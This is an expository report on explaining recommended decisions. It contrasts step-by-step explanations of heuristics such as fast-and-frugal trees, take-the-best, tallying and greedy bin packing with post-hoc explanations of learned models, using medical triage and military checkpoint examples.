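# Built-in explanations of heuristics and post-hoc explanations of learned decision models

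## Recommended decisions and two ways to explain them

A prescriptive model recommends an action. Hospitals use such models to schedule operating rooms, delivery firms to plan routes, and airlines to set prices. The people who receive the recommendations often want reasons, and there are two ways to provide them. If a short written procedure produced the recommendation, someone can report the steps it followed. If a large model trained on data produced it, the steps usually involve too much arithmetic for a reader to follow, so a second method has to construct an explanation afterwards.

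Both kinds of system implement a policy, which is a rule or function that gives an action for every situation. "Order twenty units whenever fewer than five are left" is a policy, and so is a neural network that takes in the stock record and outputs an order size. Research on explaining policies comes from operations research (the mathematical study of planning and allocation), machine learning and the psychology of decision making, which do not always use the same terms.

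### What a prescription adds to a prediction

A forecast that sixty patients will arrive on Saturday is a prediction, but a roster that puts four nurses on duty is a prescription, which raises additional questions.

Aydın, Birbil and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explainable Optimization* that an explanation of a recommended decision must make clear why plausible alternatives were not chosen. They describe a delivery driver who expects Route A from experience but receives Route B. Telling the driver that Route A has road construction today answers the question, whereas describing how the routing algorithm searched would be of little use. Constraints can raise questions too. A hospital may postpone an operation because only one anaesthetist is free, although nothing about the patient has changed. Other decisions depend on what might happen later. After a disaster, a relief agency may hold back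 supplies in case roads fail or disease breaks out, but Aydın and colleagues note that survivors who lack food and shelter may see that reserve as neglect.

The evidence is also incomplete, because a forecaster can wait until Saturday and count the patients, but nobody can observe how Saturday would have gone with a different roster. Bertsimas and Kallus, in *From Predictive to Prescriptive Analytics* (2014), pointed out that historical data contain only the outcomes that followed the decisions people took. Drissi, Ettl and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Optimal Action Trees (COAT)*, put this in standard notation. Each past case *i* has features X_i, an action T_i and an outcome Y_i(T_i), but the outcomes Y_i(t) for every other action t are missing. The value of a policy τ is the average of Y(τ(X)), which depends on the missing outcomes wherever τ departs from past practice.

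According to *Machine Learning Prescriptive Canvas for Optimizing Business Outcomes* (2022), a prescriptive model is harder to test on stored data than a predictive one, which developers can check against cases they held back from training. Comparing past groups that did and didn't receive an action can mislead. Suppose a company sends discounts mainly to customers who have stopped using its product. Those customers may leave more often than the rest even if every discount helped, because low engagement affects both who gets the discount and who leaves.

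Estimating the missing outcomes takes assumptions, and Drissi and colleagues state three:

- The data record everything that influenced both the past action and the outcome (unconfoundedness).
- Every action had some chance of occurring for every kind of case (positivity).
- The recorded outcome is the one that belongs to the action taken (consistency).

An airline that tells its staff "this price earns more" is therefore reporting an estimate, which is only as good as those assumptions.

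### Heuristics and learned models

A heuristic is an explicit, usually short decision procedure that uses only part of the information and does not guarantee the best result. The point about partial information follows *Heuristic decision making* (Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier, 2011), which describes heuristics as processes that "ignore part of the information". *Modeling fast-and-frugal heuristics* (Wang, Luan and Gigerenzer, 2022) breaks a heuristic down into rules for searching for information, stopping the search and deciding. Its main example, take-the-best, can be used to judge which of two cities is larger. It goes through the available cues in order of reliability, stops at the first one that differs between the cities, and picks the city that cue favours.

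Heuristics often leave an optimality gap, the difference between the value of a decision and the best attainable value, usually given in per cent. A delivery plan that costs 105 when the cheapest possible plan costs 100 has a gap of 5%. *Hierarchical Compositionality for An Assistive AI Agent* (2026) sets out the main views of heuristics: some researchers treat them as shortcuts or approximations of an optimal solution, some as a source of bias in human judgment, and some as simple rules that suit a particular environment. Wang and colleagues cite evidence for the last view from a test on twenty real-world prediction tasks. Take-the-best predicted new cases more accurately, on average, than multiple regression, with the largest advantage where data were scarce. A model with few adjustable numbers is less able to fit chance patterns in a small sample.

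A fast-and-frugal tree is a decision tree that poses one question at a time and can end in a decision after each one. Keller, Czienskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Assessment in Peacekeeping*, give the example of a triage procedure for mass-casualty incidents that begins with whether the person can walk; anyone who can is classed as not needing urgent help. Another example comes from a Michigan hospital whose doctors were sending about 90% of patients with chest pain to the coronary care unit, although only about 25% needed to be there. *The power of simplicity* describes how the hospital first tried a chart of about fifty probabilities, used with a pocket calculator. The chart allocated beds better than the doctors had, but they disliked using a tool they did not understand. Two researchers then replaced it with a tree of three questions, the first being whether the electrocardiogram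 showed an abnormal change in the ST segment.

Learned prescriptive models come in several forms.

**Forecast followed by optimization.** A learned model predicts unknown quantities, and an optimizer picks the best action given the predictions. *Decision-Value Attribution in Predict-then-Optimize Systems* (Ziliaskopoulos, Vinel and Smith, 2026) mentions battery operators who forecast electricity prices to schedule charging, and retailers who forecast demand to set stock levels. The paper warns that an explanation of the forecast need not explain the decision. Suppose a system recommends the faster of two routes and forecasts 30 minutes for Route A and 40 for Route B. If a rain report raises the forecast for A to 38 minutes, the system still recommends A. If the forecast rises by another three minutes, it recommends B.

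An algorithm can learn a policy from past data by searching for the one with the best estimated outcomes. Drissi and colleagues estimated how likely airline customers were to buy a premium seat at each price, then computed a decision tree that assigns prices to groups of bookings and is small enough to read. In a 17-week pilot, the tree raised upsell revenue per booking by 6.9%.

A policy can be learned by **reinforcement learning**, in which the learner tries actions, often in a simulator, and shifts towards those that bring more reward over time. *Explainable AI for Operational Research* (De Bock, Coussement and colleagues, 2023) cites a system that manages perishable stock with a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the long-run value of each possible action.

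**Language model asked for advice.** The user describes the situation in words, and the model generates a recommendation as text, often with reasons attached.

### Built-in and post-hoc explanations

A built-in explanation lists the steps the procedure followed to reach the decision. For the Michigan tree, the explanation might be: "The electrocardiogram showed an ST-segment change, so the procedure stopped at the first question and recommended the coronary care unit." A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied after a model has reached a decision. If the hospital used a neural network instead, an analyst could alter the patient's data, observe how the output changed, and report which items affected it most.

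Sheh and Monteath (2018), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, make nearly the same distinction and call the two kinds of explanation "introspective" and "post-hoc rationalisation". They add that the steps in an explanation have to mean something to the reader. Any deterministic program could print the contents of its memory at every instruction, and a neural network could print all its weights, but such a printout is useless as an explanation for all but trivial problems. They also warn that users may be unable to tell which kind of explanation they have been given.

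*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) sorts post-hoc methods into four families, which produce scores for the inputs, small sets of decisive inputs (including counterfactuals), representative past cases, or a simpler model that stands in for the original. The table defines the forms of explanation that matter most for recommended decisions and the properties people use to judge them. Its examples suppose a hospital has trained a neural network to choose between the coronary care unit and a regular bed.

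| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | A list of scores that divides responsibility for an output among the inputs | ST-segment change 0.6, chest pain 0.3, age 0.1 |
| Counterfactual explanation | A statement of which change in the inputs would have changed the decision | "With a normal electrocardiogram, the recommendation would have been a regular bed" |
| Sufficient reason | A smallest set of facts about a case that fixes the decision whatever the other facts are | Given the ST-segment change, no value of the other inputs leads to a regular bed |
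| Surrogate | A simpler model fitted to imitate another model's outputs | A three-question tree fitted to the network's recommendations |
| Fidelity | How closely an explanation or surrogate reproduces the outputs of the model it explains | The tree and the network agree on 94 of 100 patients |
| Faithfulness | Whether an explanation reports what in fact produced the decision | An account that cites the electrocardiogram is unfaithful if the network relied on the referring clinic |
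| Simulatability | Whether a person can work through the procedure by hand and reach the same output | A nurse with the patient's chart and the three questions arrives at the same bed |

A surrogate can have high fidelity to a model, matching its outputs, without being faithful to how the model decides. Suppose one clinic refers nearly all the patients with ST-segment changes. A surrogate that uses the electrocardiogram may then agree with a network that uses the clinic's name on almost every patient, but still misrepresent how the network decides. *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors* (2025) describes the surrogate route as translating a model into a more interpretable one with high fidelity to the original, which is a claim about outputs only. Some readable models are not surrogates. Drissi and colleagues stress that their price tree does not imitate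 another decision rule. The tree itself sets the price, so its branches are a built-in explanation.

*Engineering Trustworthy AI* (2024) uses a looser sense of simulatability, based on whether a user can anticipate a model's predictions. An experienced nurse might do this from familiarity alone, without being able to work through any of the model's steps.

The words "interpretable" and "explainable" cause more confusion than any of these. In *A Framework for Inherently Interpretable Optimization Models*, Goerigk and Hartisch (2022) call a framework interpretable if an easily comprehensible rule leads from the problem to the result, and explainable if someone can justify the result afterwards. They concede that "easily comprehensible" depends on the reader. Aydın and colleagues draw much the same distinction, as does *Decision-Tree Surrogates for Weak Counterfactual Explanations in Integer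 Optimization* (2026). But De Bock and colleagues use interpretability, comprehensibility and transparency interchangeably, and *Unpacking Interpretability* (2026) uses "interpretability" to mean how well people can understand and work with the solution. Practitioners are also divided, with 7 of the 15 interviewed for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) regarding "interpretable" and "explainable" as interchangeable.

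The terms "built-in" and "post-hoc" avoid most of this confusion because they describe where an explanation comes from. In this report, "interpretable" means that a person can follow the procedure's own steps, and "explainable" means that a second method provides the explanation.

### Three things "why?" can ask

Suppose a hospital postpones a patient's operation because a trauma case took the only anaesthetist. If the patient asks why, the hospital can give at least three honest answers.

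A patient whose operation is delayed can be given three kinds of explanation. The first describes what the procedure did, which was to rank the trauma case higher and assign the anaesthetist there. The second describes what would have changed the result. The operation would have gone ahead if a second anaesthetist had been on duty. The third justifies the rule itself by explaining that trauma patients go first because delay is more dangerous for them. Aydın and colleagues argue that patients whose operations are delayed need this justification, since without it they may blame the delay on administrative neglect.

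Knowing every step behind a decision does not justify it. In *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (1981), Swartout examined programs that explained themselves by translating their code, or a record of its execution, into English. They could describe what they had done but could not show that it was reasonable. Swartout observed that the knowledge behind a rule is needed only while someone is writing the program, and it does not appear in the code. Similarly, anyone can see the steps of a three-question tree, but the reason for putting the electrocardiogram first has to come from medicine and from data on past patients.

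De Bock and colleagues use a related term, "justifiability", to mean that a method's results agree with the intuition of domain experts. This is a weaker property, because the experts can all be wrong.

To judge an explanation, we therefore have to know which question it was meant to answer. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) argues that when language models explain human choices, we can't tell a successful explanation from a plausible story unless the target is stated in advance. For recommended decisions, too, a correct counterfactual is not evidence that the rule is fair, nor is a sound justification evidence that the system followed the rule.

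### Who asks

Aydın and colleagues distinguish four roles, which tend to come with different questions.

The model owner, usually the designer or the organization that runs the system, wants to know whether the model captures the problem correctly and where it could improve. To find out, the owner needs a record of what the procedure did. Southwick likewise held that designers of rule-based expert systems must be able to trace a chain of deductions to find and correct invalid ones.

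The operator is the dispatcher, nurse or scheduler who has to act on the recommendation. Operators ask which constraints most affect a schedule, or whether a route will fail if traffic rises by 15%. A summary may be enough on an ordinary day, but operators need detail about individual constraints when there is a serious failure.

The affected party is the driver, patient or citizen subject to the decision. A driver who asks "Why was I assigned this shift?" may want the steps that led to the assignment or a justification for it, while a patient who asks "What would change my surgery timing?" wants a counterfactual. Goerigk and Hartisch cite older studies in which justifications mattered more to non-experts than explanations of how a system reached its answer.

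The oversight body, such as a regulator or auditor, asks whether decisions discriminate against protected groups and whether anyone can prove that the system enforced its fairness constraints. It needs a justification of the rule and evidence that the system followed it, so a plausible explanation alone is not enough.

The same explanation can be useful to some of these people and not to others. Aydın and colleagues mention a job candidate who learns that a younger applicant would have been hired. The candidate can't act on that counterfactual, but it could be the most useful evidence in the file for a regulator investigating age discrimination.

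## How to write an explanation from a heuristic's steps

To explain a decision that came from a heuristic, start with a log of what the procedure did with the case, then turn the log into sentences. This takes five steps:

1. Write down each question in the order the procedure reached it, with the answer.
2. Mark where the procedure stopped and which action followed.
3. Name the other available actions and the step that ruled each one out. If the procedure never looked at some fact or alternative, mention that too.
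4. Change one answer at a time, run the procedure again, and note which changes lead to a different action.
5. Put the result into words the reader uses.

Katsikopoulos and Canellas (2022), in *Decoding human behavior with big data?*, set a similar standard for explaining human decisions. A process-based explanation gives the order in which someone handled information and how they combined it to make a choice. They also cite the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, which encourages users of algorithms to explain both the general procedure and the specific decision, but a log covers only the specific decision.

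The method works only if the procedure fixes its steps in advance. Keller and Katsikopoulos (2016), in *On the role of psychological heuristics in operational research*, discuss a "threat assessment process" that lists things for soldiers to look at but does not specify how to combine them. They warn that soldiers could base a decision on a single fact and afterwards describe it in the process's terms. Such an account would be post-hoc, even though an official procedure exists. For a built-in explanation, someone has to log the steps while the procedure runs.

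### Fast-and-frugal trees

Luan, Schooler and Gigerenzer (2011), in *A Signal-Detection Analysis of Fast-and-Frugal Trees*, define a fast-and-frugal tree with *m* questions as a decision tree with *m* + 1 exits. Each of the first *m* − 1 questions has one exit, and the last has two. For a given order of questions, the designer chooses which answer leads out of the tree at each of the first *m* − 1 questions, which gives 2^(*m*−1) exit patterns. The questions can be arranged in *m*! orders, so three questions allow 6 × 4 = 24 trees.

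Keller and Katsikopoulos built a three-question tree for NATO soldiers in Afghanistan, who had to judge whether an approaching vehicle was carrying a suicide attacker:

1. Does the vehicle carry more than one person? If so, class it as not hostile and stop.
2. Is the vehicle complying, that is, slowing down, stopping or moving out of the way when soldiers signal? If not, class it as hostile and stop.
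3. Are there any other threat cues? If so, class it as hostile; if not, class it as not hostile.

In *Human and Artificial Decision Making*, Katsikopoulos (2024) defines a threat cue as any information that makes a car seem suspicious, such as an intelligence report.

One of the incident reports that Keller and Katsikopoulos reproduce concerns a white Toyota with two people in it. The car approached too fast and did not stop when soldiers told it to, and there was recent intelligence about a possible suicide attack in a Toyota of the same model. The soldiers fired and wounded both people, one of them a child. An explanation from the tree would have read:

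"The car carried two people, so the procedure stopped at the first question and classed the car as not hostile. It did not use the car's failure to stop or the intelligence report. If the driver had been alone, the procedure would have gone on to the second question and classed the car as hostile because it failed to stop."

The explanation is short because it contains only the questions on the path to the exit. It leaves out everything further down, including two facts that many readers would expect to matter, so the second sentence is needed to state that the procedure ignored them.

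A counterfactual may depend on a cue that nobody checked. Suppose a lone driver ignores the signal to stop. The car is classed as hostile at the second question, so no one has to check for other threat cues. The explanation can correctly include "with a passenger in the car, the result would have been not hostile". If the driver had slowed down, however, the third question would have applied, so the correct counterfactual is "if the driver had slowed down, the result would have depended on whether there were other threat cues". Writing "the result would have been not hostile" would assume that there were none.

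For trees with yes-or-no questions, a theorem makes such checks quick. *Transparent, simple and robust fast-and-frugal trees and their construction* (2022) credits it to Martignon, Vitouch, Takezawa and Forster. Each case becomes a string of digits in the order of the questions, with 1 for an answer that points towards an attack and 0 for an answer that points away from one. Each tree has a single "splitting profile". Cases that come before it in dictionary order go to one class, and the rest go to the other. For the checkpoint tree the splitting profile is 101. The Toyota was 011, which comes earlier, so it was classified as not hostile. Changing the first digit, which records the answer about the number of people in the car, gives 111, which is hostile. Changing only the other digits, one or both, makes no difference.

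Keller and Katsikopoulos applied the tree to 1,060 reports of incidents between January 2004 and December 2009. Seven were suicide attacks. In the other 1,053 incidents the people in the vehicles were civilians, and the soldiers killed or injured 204 of them. The table shows which of the tree's four exits these civilian vehicles reached.

| Answers | Tree's class | Civilian vehicles | Civilians killed or injured by soldiers | Civilians the tree would class as hostile |
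|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than one person | Not hostile | 890 | 183 | 0 |
| One person, not complying | Hostile | 74 | 10 | 74 |
| One person, complying, other threat cues | Hostile | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| One person, complying, no other threat cues | Not hostile | 85 | 8 | 0 |
| Total | | 1,053 | 204 | 78 |

The researchers calculated that the tree would have cut civilian casualties by just over 60%, from 204 to 78. They applied the tree retrospectively to written reports, and no soldier used it in these incidents. But they had built the tree before they obtained the reports, so they did not fit it to the data.

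The figure of 78 also rests on two assumptions. The first is that every lone driver whom the tree classes as hostile becomes a casualty. This probably makes the figure too high, since soldiers killed or injured only 10 people in incidents with the 74 lone drivers who did not comply. The second is that there are no casualties among the other 975 vehicles. This is optimistic if soldiers keep firing warning shots, since 33 civilians were casualties in incidents that never went beyond a warning shot.

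Much less is known about how well the tree would have detected attackers. All seven successful attackers were alone, so the tree would not have cleared them at its first question. But the reports on those attacks don't record whether the drivers complied or showed other threat cues, so we can't tell how many the tree would have caught.

The tree classes a vehicle as hostile or not hostile, but soldiers still have to choose between shouting, showing a weapon, firing a warning shot, disabling the vehicle and destroying it. In the reports, going from a warning shot to a disabling or lethal shot made casualties much more likely but increased compliance little or not at all. Keller and Katsikopoulos conclude that it makes little sense to go beyond a warning shot when the tree classes a vehicle as not hostile. A full explanation of what a soldier did needs another line in the log, stating the rule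 that links the class to the level of force.

### Take-the-best

Take-the-best chooses between two options using the first cue that separates them, as in the earlier example of the two cities. Wang and colleagues rank the cues by a measure called validity. If no cue separates the options, the procedure chooses at random.

The validity of a cue is *v* = *C*/(*C* + *W*), where *C* is the number of pairs in which the cue points to the correct option and *W* is the number in which it points to the wrong one. Pairs in which the cue has the same value for both options are not counted. If a cue differs between the options in 100 pairs and points to the correct option in 80 of them, its validity is 0.8.

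*Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way* (Gigerenzer and Goldstein, 1996) presented the original version, which is for judgments from memory and begins with an extra step. If a person recognises only one of two cities, they choose it as the larger without considering any other cue. If they recognise both, they retrieve the cues one by one until a cue decides the choice. A cue does this when one city has a positive value, such as a football team in the top league, and the other has a negative or unknown value.

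Unknown values need care in the explanation. In one of Gigerenzer and Goldstein's examples, a person compares cities *b* and *c*. On the best cue, *b* has a negative value and the value for *c* is unknown, so the search continues. On the second cue *b* is positive and *c* is negative, and the procedure picks *b*. It would be wrong to report that the cities "tied" on the best cue. A better explanation is:

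"The best cue did not distinguish *b* from *c*, because its value for *c* was unknown. The second cue favoured *b*, so the procedure chose *b* and stopped. If *c* had been known to have a positive value on the best cue, the procedure would have chosen *c*."

The last sentence tells the reader which missing fact is worth looking up.

Similar procedures can recommend an action. Keller and Katsikopoulos describe a person choosing a flat who ranks price first and contract length second, and who ignores small differences. Two flats differ in rent by 50 euros a month and in contract length by a year. The explanation might be: "The difference in rent was too small to decide between the flats. The procedure chose the second flat because its contract is a year longer. It did not compare distances to the town centre." Strict take-the-best would have chosen by rent alone, because it requires no minimum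 difference.

An explanation from take-the-best contains the cue that decided the matter and any earlier cues that failed to. It omits the later cues, however many of them favoured the other option, because they cannot outweigh the first cue that separates the two. *Evaluating the coherence of Take-the-best in structured environments* (Lee and Zhang, 2012) names two regularities that the procedure relies on to ignore them. Information found early has to be more important than information found later, and has to be a good predictor of it. A reader who doubts the recommendation can check whether both regularities hold for that kind of decision.

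### Tallying

Tallying counts how many of *n* yes-or-no cues are positive and puts a case in category A if the count is at least a cutoff *k*. Every cue has the same weight.

The best-known example is a forecast, but a tally that recommends an action works in the same way. The historian Allan Lichtman's "Keys to the White House" consist of 13 statements about a US presidential election, such as "the economy is not in recession during the campaign". If six or more are false, the rule predicts that the party holding the White House will lose. Katsikopoulos reports that in September 2016 Lichtman counted six false statements. An explanation of the forecast would be:

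"Six of the 13 statements were false. The president's party had lost ground in the House of Representatives, its candidate was not the sitting president, and there was a significant third-party campaign. The administration had made no major change in national policy and had no major foreign or military success, and the candidate was not charismatic or a national hero. The rule predicts a win for the challenger when six or more statements are false, so it predicted a win for Donald Trump. If any one of the six had been true, the rule would have predicted a win for Hillary Clinton."

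The explanation contains a count, a cutoff and the cues that made up the count. The writer has to list the false statements in some order, such as the third-party campaign before the lack of a foreign success, but the order did not affect the result. Phrases such as "mainly because" or "the deciding factor was" would therefore misreport the procedure, even when the count equals the cutoff.

A tally can also have too many counterfactuals to list. In 2012 Lichtman found three statements false and ten true, so three more false statements would have reversed his forecast that Barack Obama would win. There are 120 ways to choose those three from the ten. Reporting only one combination would make its three statements look special, when all ten count equally. A more accurate explanation is "three more false statements, whichever they were, would have reversed the forecast". For a person who wants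 to change a decision about themselves, the explanation can then list the cues they can influence.

A full tally uses every cue, unlike trees and take-the-best, which leave some information unread. Its explanation cannot include the relative importance of the cues because tallying weights them all equally; a recession and an uncharismatic candidate, for example, each add one to the count.

### Greedy construction

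Many planning problems require a set of linked decisions, such as a route, a timetable or a loading plan. A greedy construction heuristic builds the plan one piece at a time. At each step it scores the available options by a fixed rule, takes the one with the best score, and never revises that choice. Keller and Katsikopoulos give the familiar example of a traveller who has to visit several towns and always goes to the closest unvisited one.

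BestFit is a greedy heuristic for packing items into bins. It places each item in the bin where it leaves the least free space, provided the item fits. Suppose there are three bins with a capacity of 150 units each. The first has 52 units free, the second has 70, and the third is empty, so it has 150. If the next item takes up 48 units, the explanation is:

"The item fits in all three bins. It would leave 4 units free in the first bin, 22 in the second and 102 in the third. BestFit uses the bin that would have the least space left, so it put the item in the first. An item of 53 to 70 units would have gone into the second."

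Now suppose that the next item had been one of 40 units, with the bins in the same starting state:

"The item fits in all three bins. It would leave 12 units free in the first bin, 30 in the second and 110 in the third. BestFit picks the bin that would have the least space left, so it chose the first. If the second bin had had between 40 and 51 units free, BestFit would have chosen it instead."

These explanations give a score for every alternative, so they usually explain more fully than a tree could why the second bin wasn't chosen. They also have to name the rule, because a simpler heuristic that takes the first bin with enough room would have made the same two choices for a different reason.

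The explanation leaves out what happens before and after the step. If the two items arrive one after the other, the item of 48 goes first and leaves only 4 units free in the first bin, so the item of 40 has to go into the second. A log of that second step alone would record that the first bin was too full, but not how it filled up. An explanation of a decision late in a long plan may need to include the earlier step that ruled out an option.

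Later items can also turn a sensible step into a poor one. Start again from 52, 70 and 150 units free, and suppose items of 40, 52 and 30 arrive in that order. BestFit puts the 40 in the first bin, leaving 12, and the 52 in the second, leaving 18. The 30 fits in neither, so BestFit opens the empty third bin. A planner who knew all the sizes in advance could have put the 52 in the first bin and the 40 and the 30 in the second, filling both exactly. Each line of BestFit's log is correct, but the log doesn't show that the plan used one bin too many. Someone has to compare the finished plan with a better one to find that out, so the writer needs to report the optimality gap separately.

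### Recording the designer's choices

A log records the answers to a heuristic's questions. A designer chose those questions beforehand, along with their order, the exits and the thresholds. Swartout pointed out that the knowledge behind an expert system's rules does not appear in its code, and the same is true of the knowledge behind all these choices.

Two careful attempts at the same problem can produce different questions. Keller, Czienskowski and Feufel (2014), in *Tying up loose ends*, also worked on the checkpoint problem and found six possible cues. The experts they interviewed advised using no more than three, because soldiers may have only a few seconds to decide. They kept the number of occupants, asked about speed where the other tree asks about compliance, and grouped the rarer cues under "other threat information". A lone driver who approaches slowly but ignores the signal to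 stop would seem safe if judged by speed but alarming if judged by compliance. The grouped question also produces a vague log entry, "Other threat information: yes", unless the soldier notes what the information was.

Luan and colleagues proved that swapping the last two questions in a three-question tree does not affect its accuracy, provided the exits lead to the same classes. The checkpoint tree classes a vehicle as hostile if the driver is alone and either fails to comply or shows another threat cue, so swapping its second and third questions would leave every classification the same. But the swap would change the explanation for a lone driver who failed to comply and also matched an intelligence report, because the tree would stop at the report instead of the failure to comply.

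Exits determine which kind of mistake the procedure tends to make. Luan and colleagues kept the three questions of the Michigan heart tree in their original order and compared the four exit patterns on data from 89 patients. Their bias score, which falls as a tree sends more patients to coronary care, was 0.37 for the tree that requires all three warning signs, −0.88 for the hospital's tree, and −1.47 for the tree that requires only one sign. If the checkpoint tree had treated "one person in the vehicle" as an immediate sign of hostility, it would have classed at least 163 civilian vehicles as hostile instead of 78, based on the figures in the table above.

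The log should hold the measured value and the threshold as well as the "yes" or "no", because the answer alone doesn't show how close the case was. *Transparent, simple and robust fast-and-frugal trees and their construction* describes a procedure from the German city of Tübingen for deciding which Covid patients needed a hospital bed. Doctors there agreed from shared experience that an oxygen saturation below 90 signalled high risk, though in some cases they used 85. A patient at 87 would count as high risk under the first threshold but not under the second.

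All these choices often depend on a measure of success. The same paper follows a fictional doctor as she rebuilds the heart tree from the records of the 89 patients, 15 of whom had heart attacks. Asking only about chest pain would send 50 patients to coronary care, including 12 of the 15. Asking only about an ST-segment change would send 33, including 13 of the 15. The doctor wants to save beds, so she judges questions by the share of patients sent to the unit who have heart attacks, and on that measure the ST segment comes first. Adding chest pain as a second question catches all 15 heart attacks but lowers the share from almost 40% to 25%, and the third question raises it to 30%. She could also have considered keeping patients with an ST-segment change but no chest pain out of the unit, but 3 of those 10 patients had heart attacks, which is a good reason to keep the exit after the first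 question. The log of a patient's case would not include any of this reasoning.

The reasons for choosing a procedure belong in a design record that accompanies it. *Tying up loose ends* describes a method that can serve as a template, because its phases produce most of what the record needs. The designers list the possible questions and actions with the practical limits on each, measure how well each question separates the cases, simulate every feasible tree, and select one according to the organisation's priorities. The record should also name whoever set those priorities, since managers and front-line staff may weigh a missed threat against a false alarm differently.

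For the checkpoint tree, much of the record can be filled in from the reasons that Keller and Katsikopoulos give:

| Choice | What the log contains | What the design record adds |
|---|---|---|
| First question | The vehicle carried more than one person | Suicide attackers are valuable to insurgents, who are unlikely to spend several on one car; all the experts interviewed agreed |
| Order | Occupants came before compliance | Most vehicles in Afghanistan carry more than one person, so the first question clears most of them at once |
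| First exit | More than one person led to "not hostile" | Treating every lone driver as hostile would cause too many false alarms |
| Third question | The driver complied, and the procedure went on | An attacker may comply in order to get close |
| Meaning of an answer | The vehicle did not comply | Complying means slowing down, stopping or moving out of the way on a signal |
| Review | Nothing | The tree needs changing if attackers start to travel in pairs |

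The last row needs a date and a person responsible for it, because an explanation drawn from the log would look just as convincing the day after attackers changed their methods.

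## How to judge whether the steps explain the decision

A log of a procedure's steps, recorded as it runs, is faithful by construction. It would always agree with the procedure's outputs, even if no reader could use it. Built-in explanations therefore need other tests.

| Property | Test | How a log can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Short enough to follow | Give people the procedure and the facts of a case, and see whether they reach the same output by hand | The run took thousands of steps |
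| Understandable terms | Ask two readers to answer the procedure's questions from the same case file, and compare their answers | A step uses a quantity that means nothing to the reader |
| No irrelevant conditions | Remove one fact at a time and check whether the others still fix the decision | The log lists a fact that made no difference |
| A justified rule | Ask for a reason that predicts where the rule will do badly, then check the prediction | The steps are clear, but nobody can say why they should lead to a good decision |

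### Length

Local search starts from a complete plan, tries small changes and keeps the ones that help. A roster that gives 40 nurses one shift each has 780 possible swaps between two nurses, so a run that checks every swap in each of 100 rounds produces 78,000 log entries. Every entry is accurate, but a nurse who wants to know why she has Saturday night will find only a list of swaps that did or did not improve the roster's overall score.

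Branch-and-bound, a method that finds provably optimal plans, has the same problem. It divides the possible plans into groups, calculates a limit on how good each group's plans could be, and discards any group that cannot beat the best plan found so far. The log amounts to a proof that the recommended plan is optimal, but most of it concerns plans that nobody proposed.

One solution is to write a separate account. *A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems* (Lacave and Diez, 2004) describes a prototype called REX that does this. Its designers had observed that people who explain how they solved a problem leave out many of their steps and sometimes add arguments they did not use. REX filters clues from an expert system's reasoning and combines them with separate knowledge about the subject. The result is easier to read than a log, but it is a post-hoc explanation, and some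 of its arguments may not have been used in the decision.

For problems defined by constraints, such as rosters and timetables, step-wise explanations are a stricter alternative. *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles* (Foschini, Defresne and colleagues, 2026) defines a step as a set of established facts *E*, a set of constraints *S*, and a set of new facts *N* that follow from *E* and *S* together. Later steps can use the facts that earlier steps derived. In a nurse roster, one step might assign a nurse to the night shift because the other nurses asked for earlier shifts and the night shift needs a minimum number of staff.

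Software can check a step by contradiction. To confirm that *x* must equal *v*, it assumes that *x* does not equal *v* and looks for a solution consistent with *E*, *S* and that assumption. If there is none, the step is correct. A step is minimal if removing any one fact or constraint from it would make such a solution possible.

A separate method generates the step-wise explanations, so they may not reflect how the solver found the roster. They show that the constraints force each assignment, so they cannot explain a choice between two rosters that both satisfy every constraint. If the constraints allow either of two nurses to work on Tuesday night, no step can show why the solver chose one over the other.

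Several alternative minimal steps can often explain the same fact, and the shortest is not always the easiest to understand. Foschini and colleagues show two explanations of why a Sudoku cell must contain a 6. One uses four filled cells and three rules, two about blocks and one about a row. The other uses eight filled cells but only one rule, about a block. They consider the second easier to understand, although it has nine parts instead of seven.

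Their method learns from people's choices which steps they find easier. It scores a step by a weighted count of its parts, with lower scores being better, and asks a person to choose between two steps. It then adjusts the weights:

*w*(new) = *w*(old) + *η* × (*φ*(rejected step) − *φ*(chosen step))

Here *φ* counts the parts of each kind in a step, and *η* sets the size of the adjustment. Suppose every weight starts at 1, *η* is 0.1, and a person chooses the eight-cell explanation. The weight on filled cells falls to 0.6, and the weights on block rules and row rules rise to 1.1. The eight-cell explanation now scores 5.9 and the four-cell one 5.7, so the method would still pick the four-cell one. After one more choice of the same kind, the scores are 2.8 and 4.4, and the method would pick the eight-cell one. The full method also rescales the counts so that large ones do not dominate.

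Foschini and colleagues also improved the choice of pairs. An earlier method, the Choice Perceptron, often paired the first step with an alternative that was no better in any respect, so the person's answer was easy to guess. In their version, MACHOP, the alternative has to be better in at least one respect. MACHOP also favours comparisons on features that seem important or that it has rarely tested.

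The researchers tested MACHOP and the Choice Perceptron with 30 people solving Sudoku puzzles. After 30 comparisons, participants preferred MACHOP's steps to the smallest possible steps in 70.7% of cases and the smallest steps in 10.8%, with no preference in the rest. After only 10 comparisons, they had preferred the smallest steps by 52.2% to 25.2%. They preferred the Choice Perceptron's steps in 44.8% of cases after 30 comparisons and 38.8% after 50, compared with 72.6% for MACHOP's after 50. The study measured which explanations people liked, which may not be the ones they understand best. The results may also not carry over to hospital rosters, which have many more kinds of constraint than a Sudoku.

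### Terms

A short log can still be hard to understand. Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, mention a rule for scheduling jobs on computer clusters, which sorts them by the formula

log₁₀(*r*) × *n* + 870 × log₁₀(*s*)

where *r* is the time of the job's release, *n* is the number of machines it needs and *s* is its size. A job with *r* = 1,000, *n* = 4 and *s* = 100 scores 1,752. Anyone with a calculator can reproduce that number, and each letter stands for something familiar. But the logarithm of a release time multiplied by a number of machines does not correspond to anything a scheduler would recognise, so telling someone their job's score explains very little.

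Different readers also need different terms. Lacave and Diez describe a version of the medical expert system MYCIN in which Wallis and Shortliffe rated every rule and concept for complexity and importance. The program chose what to include in an explanation based on these ratings, the user's expertise and how much detail the user wanted. A specialist and a newcomer could therefore receive different explanations of the same conclusion.

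Vague terms, such as "other threat cues" in the checkpoint tree, are a problem even for experts. Before anyone uses the procedure, the designer can find these terms by asking two people to answer its questions for a few old cases and checking where they disagree.

### Irrelevant conditions

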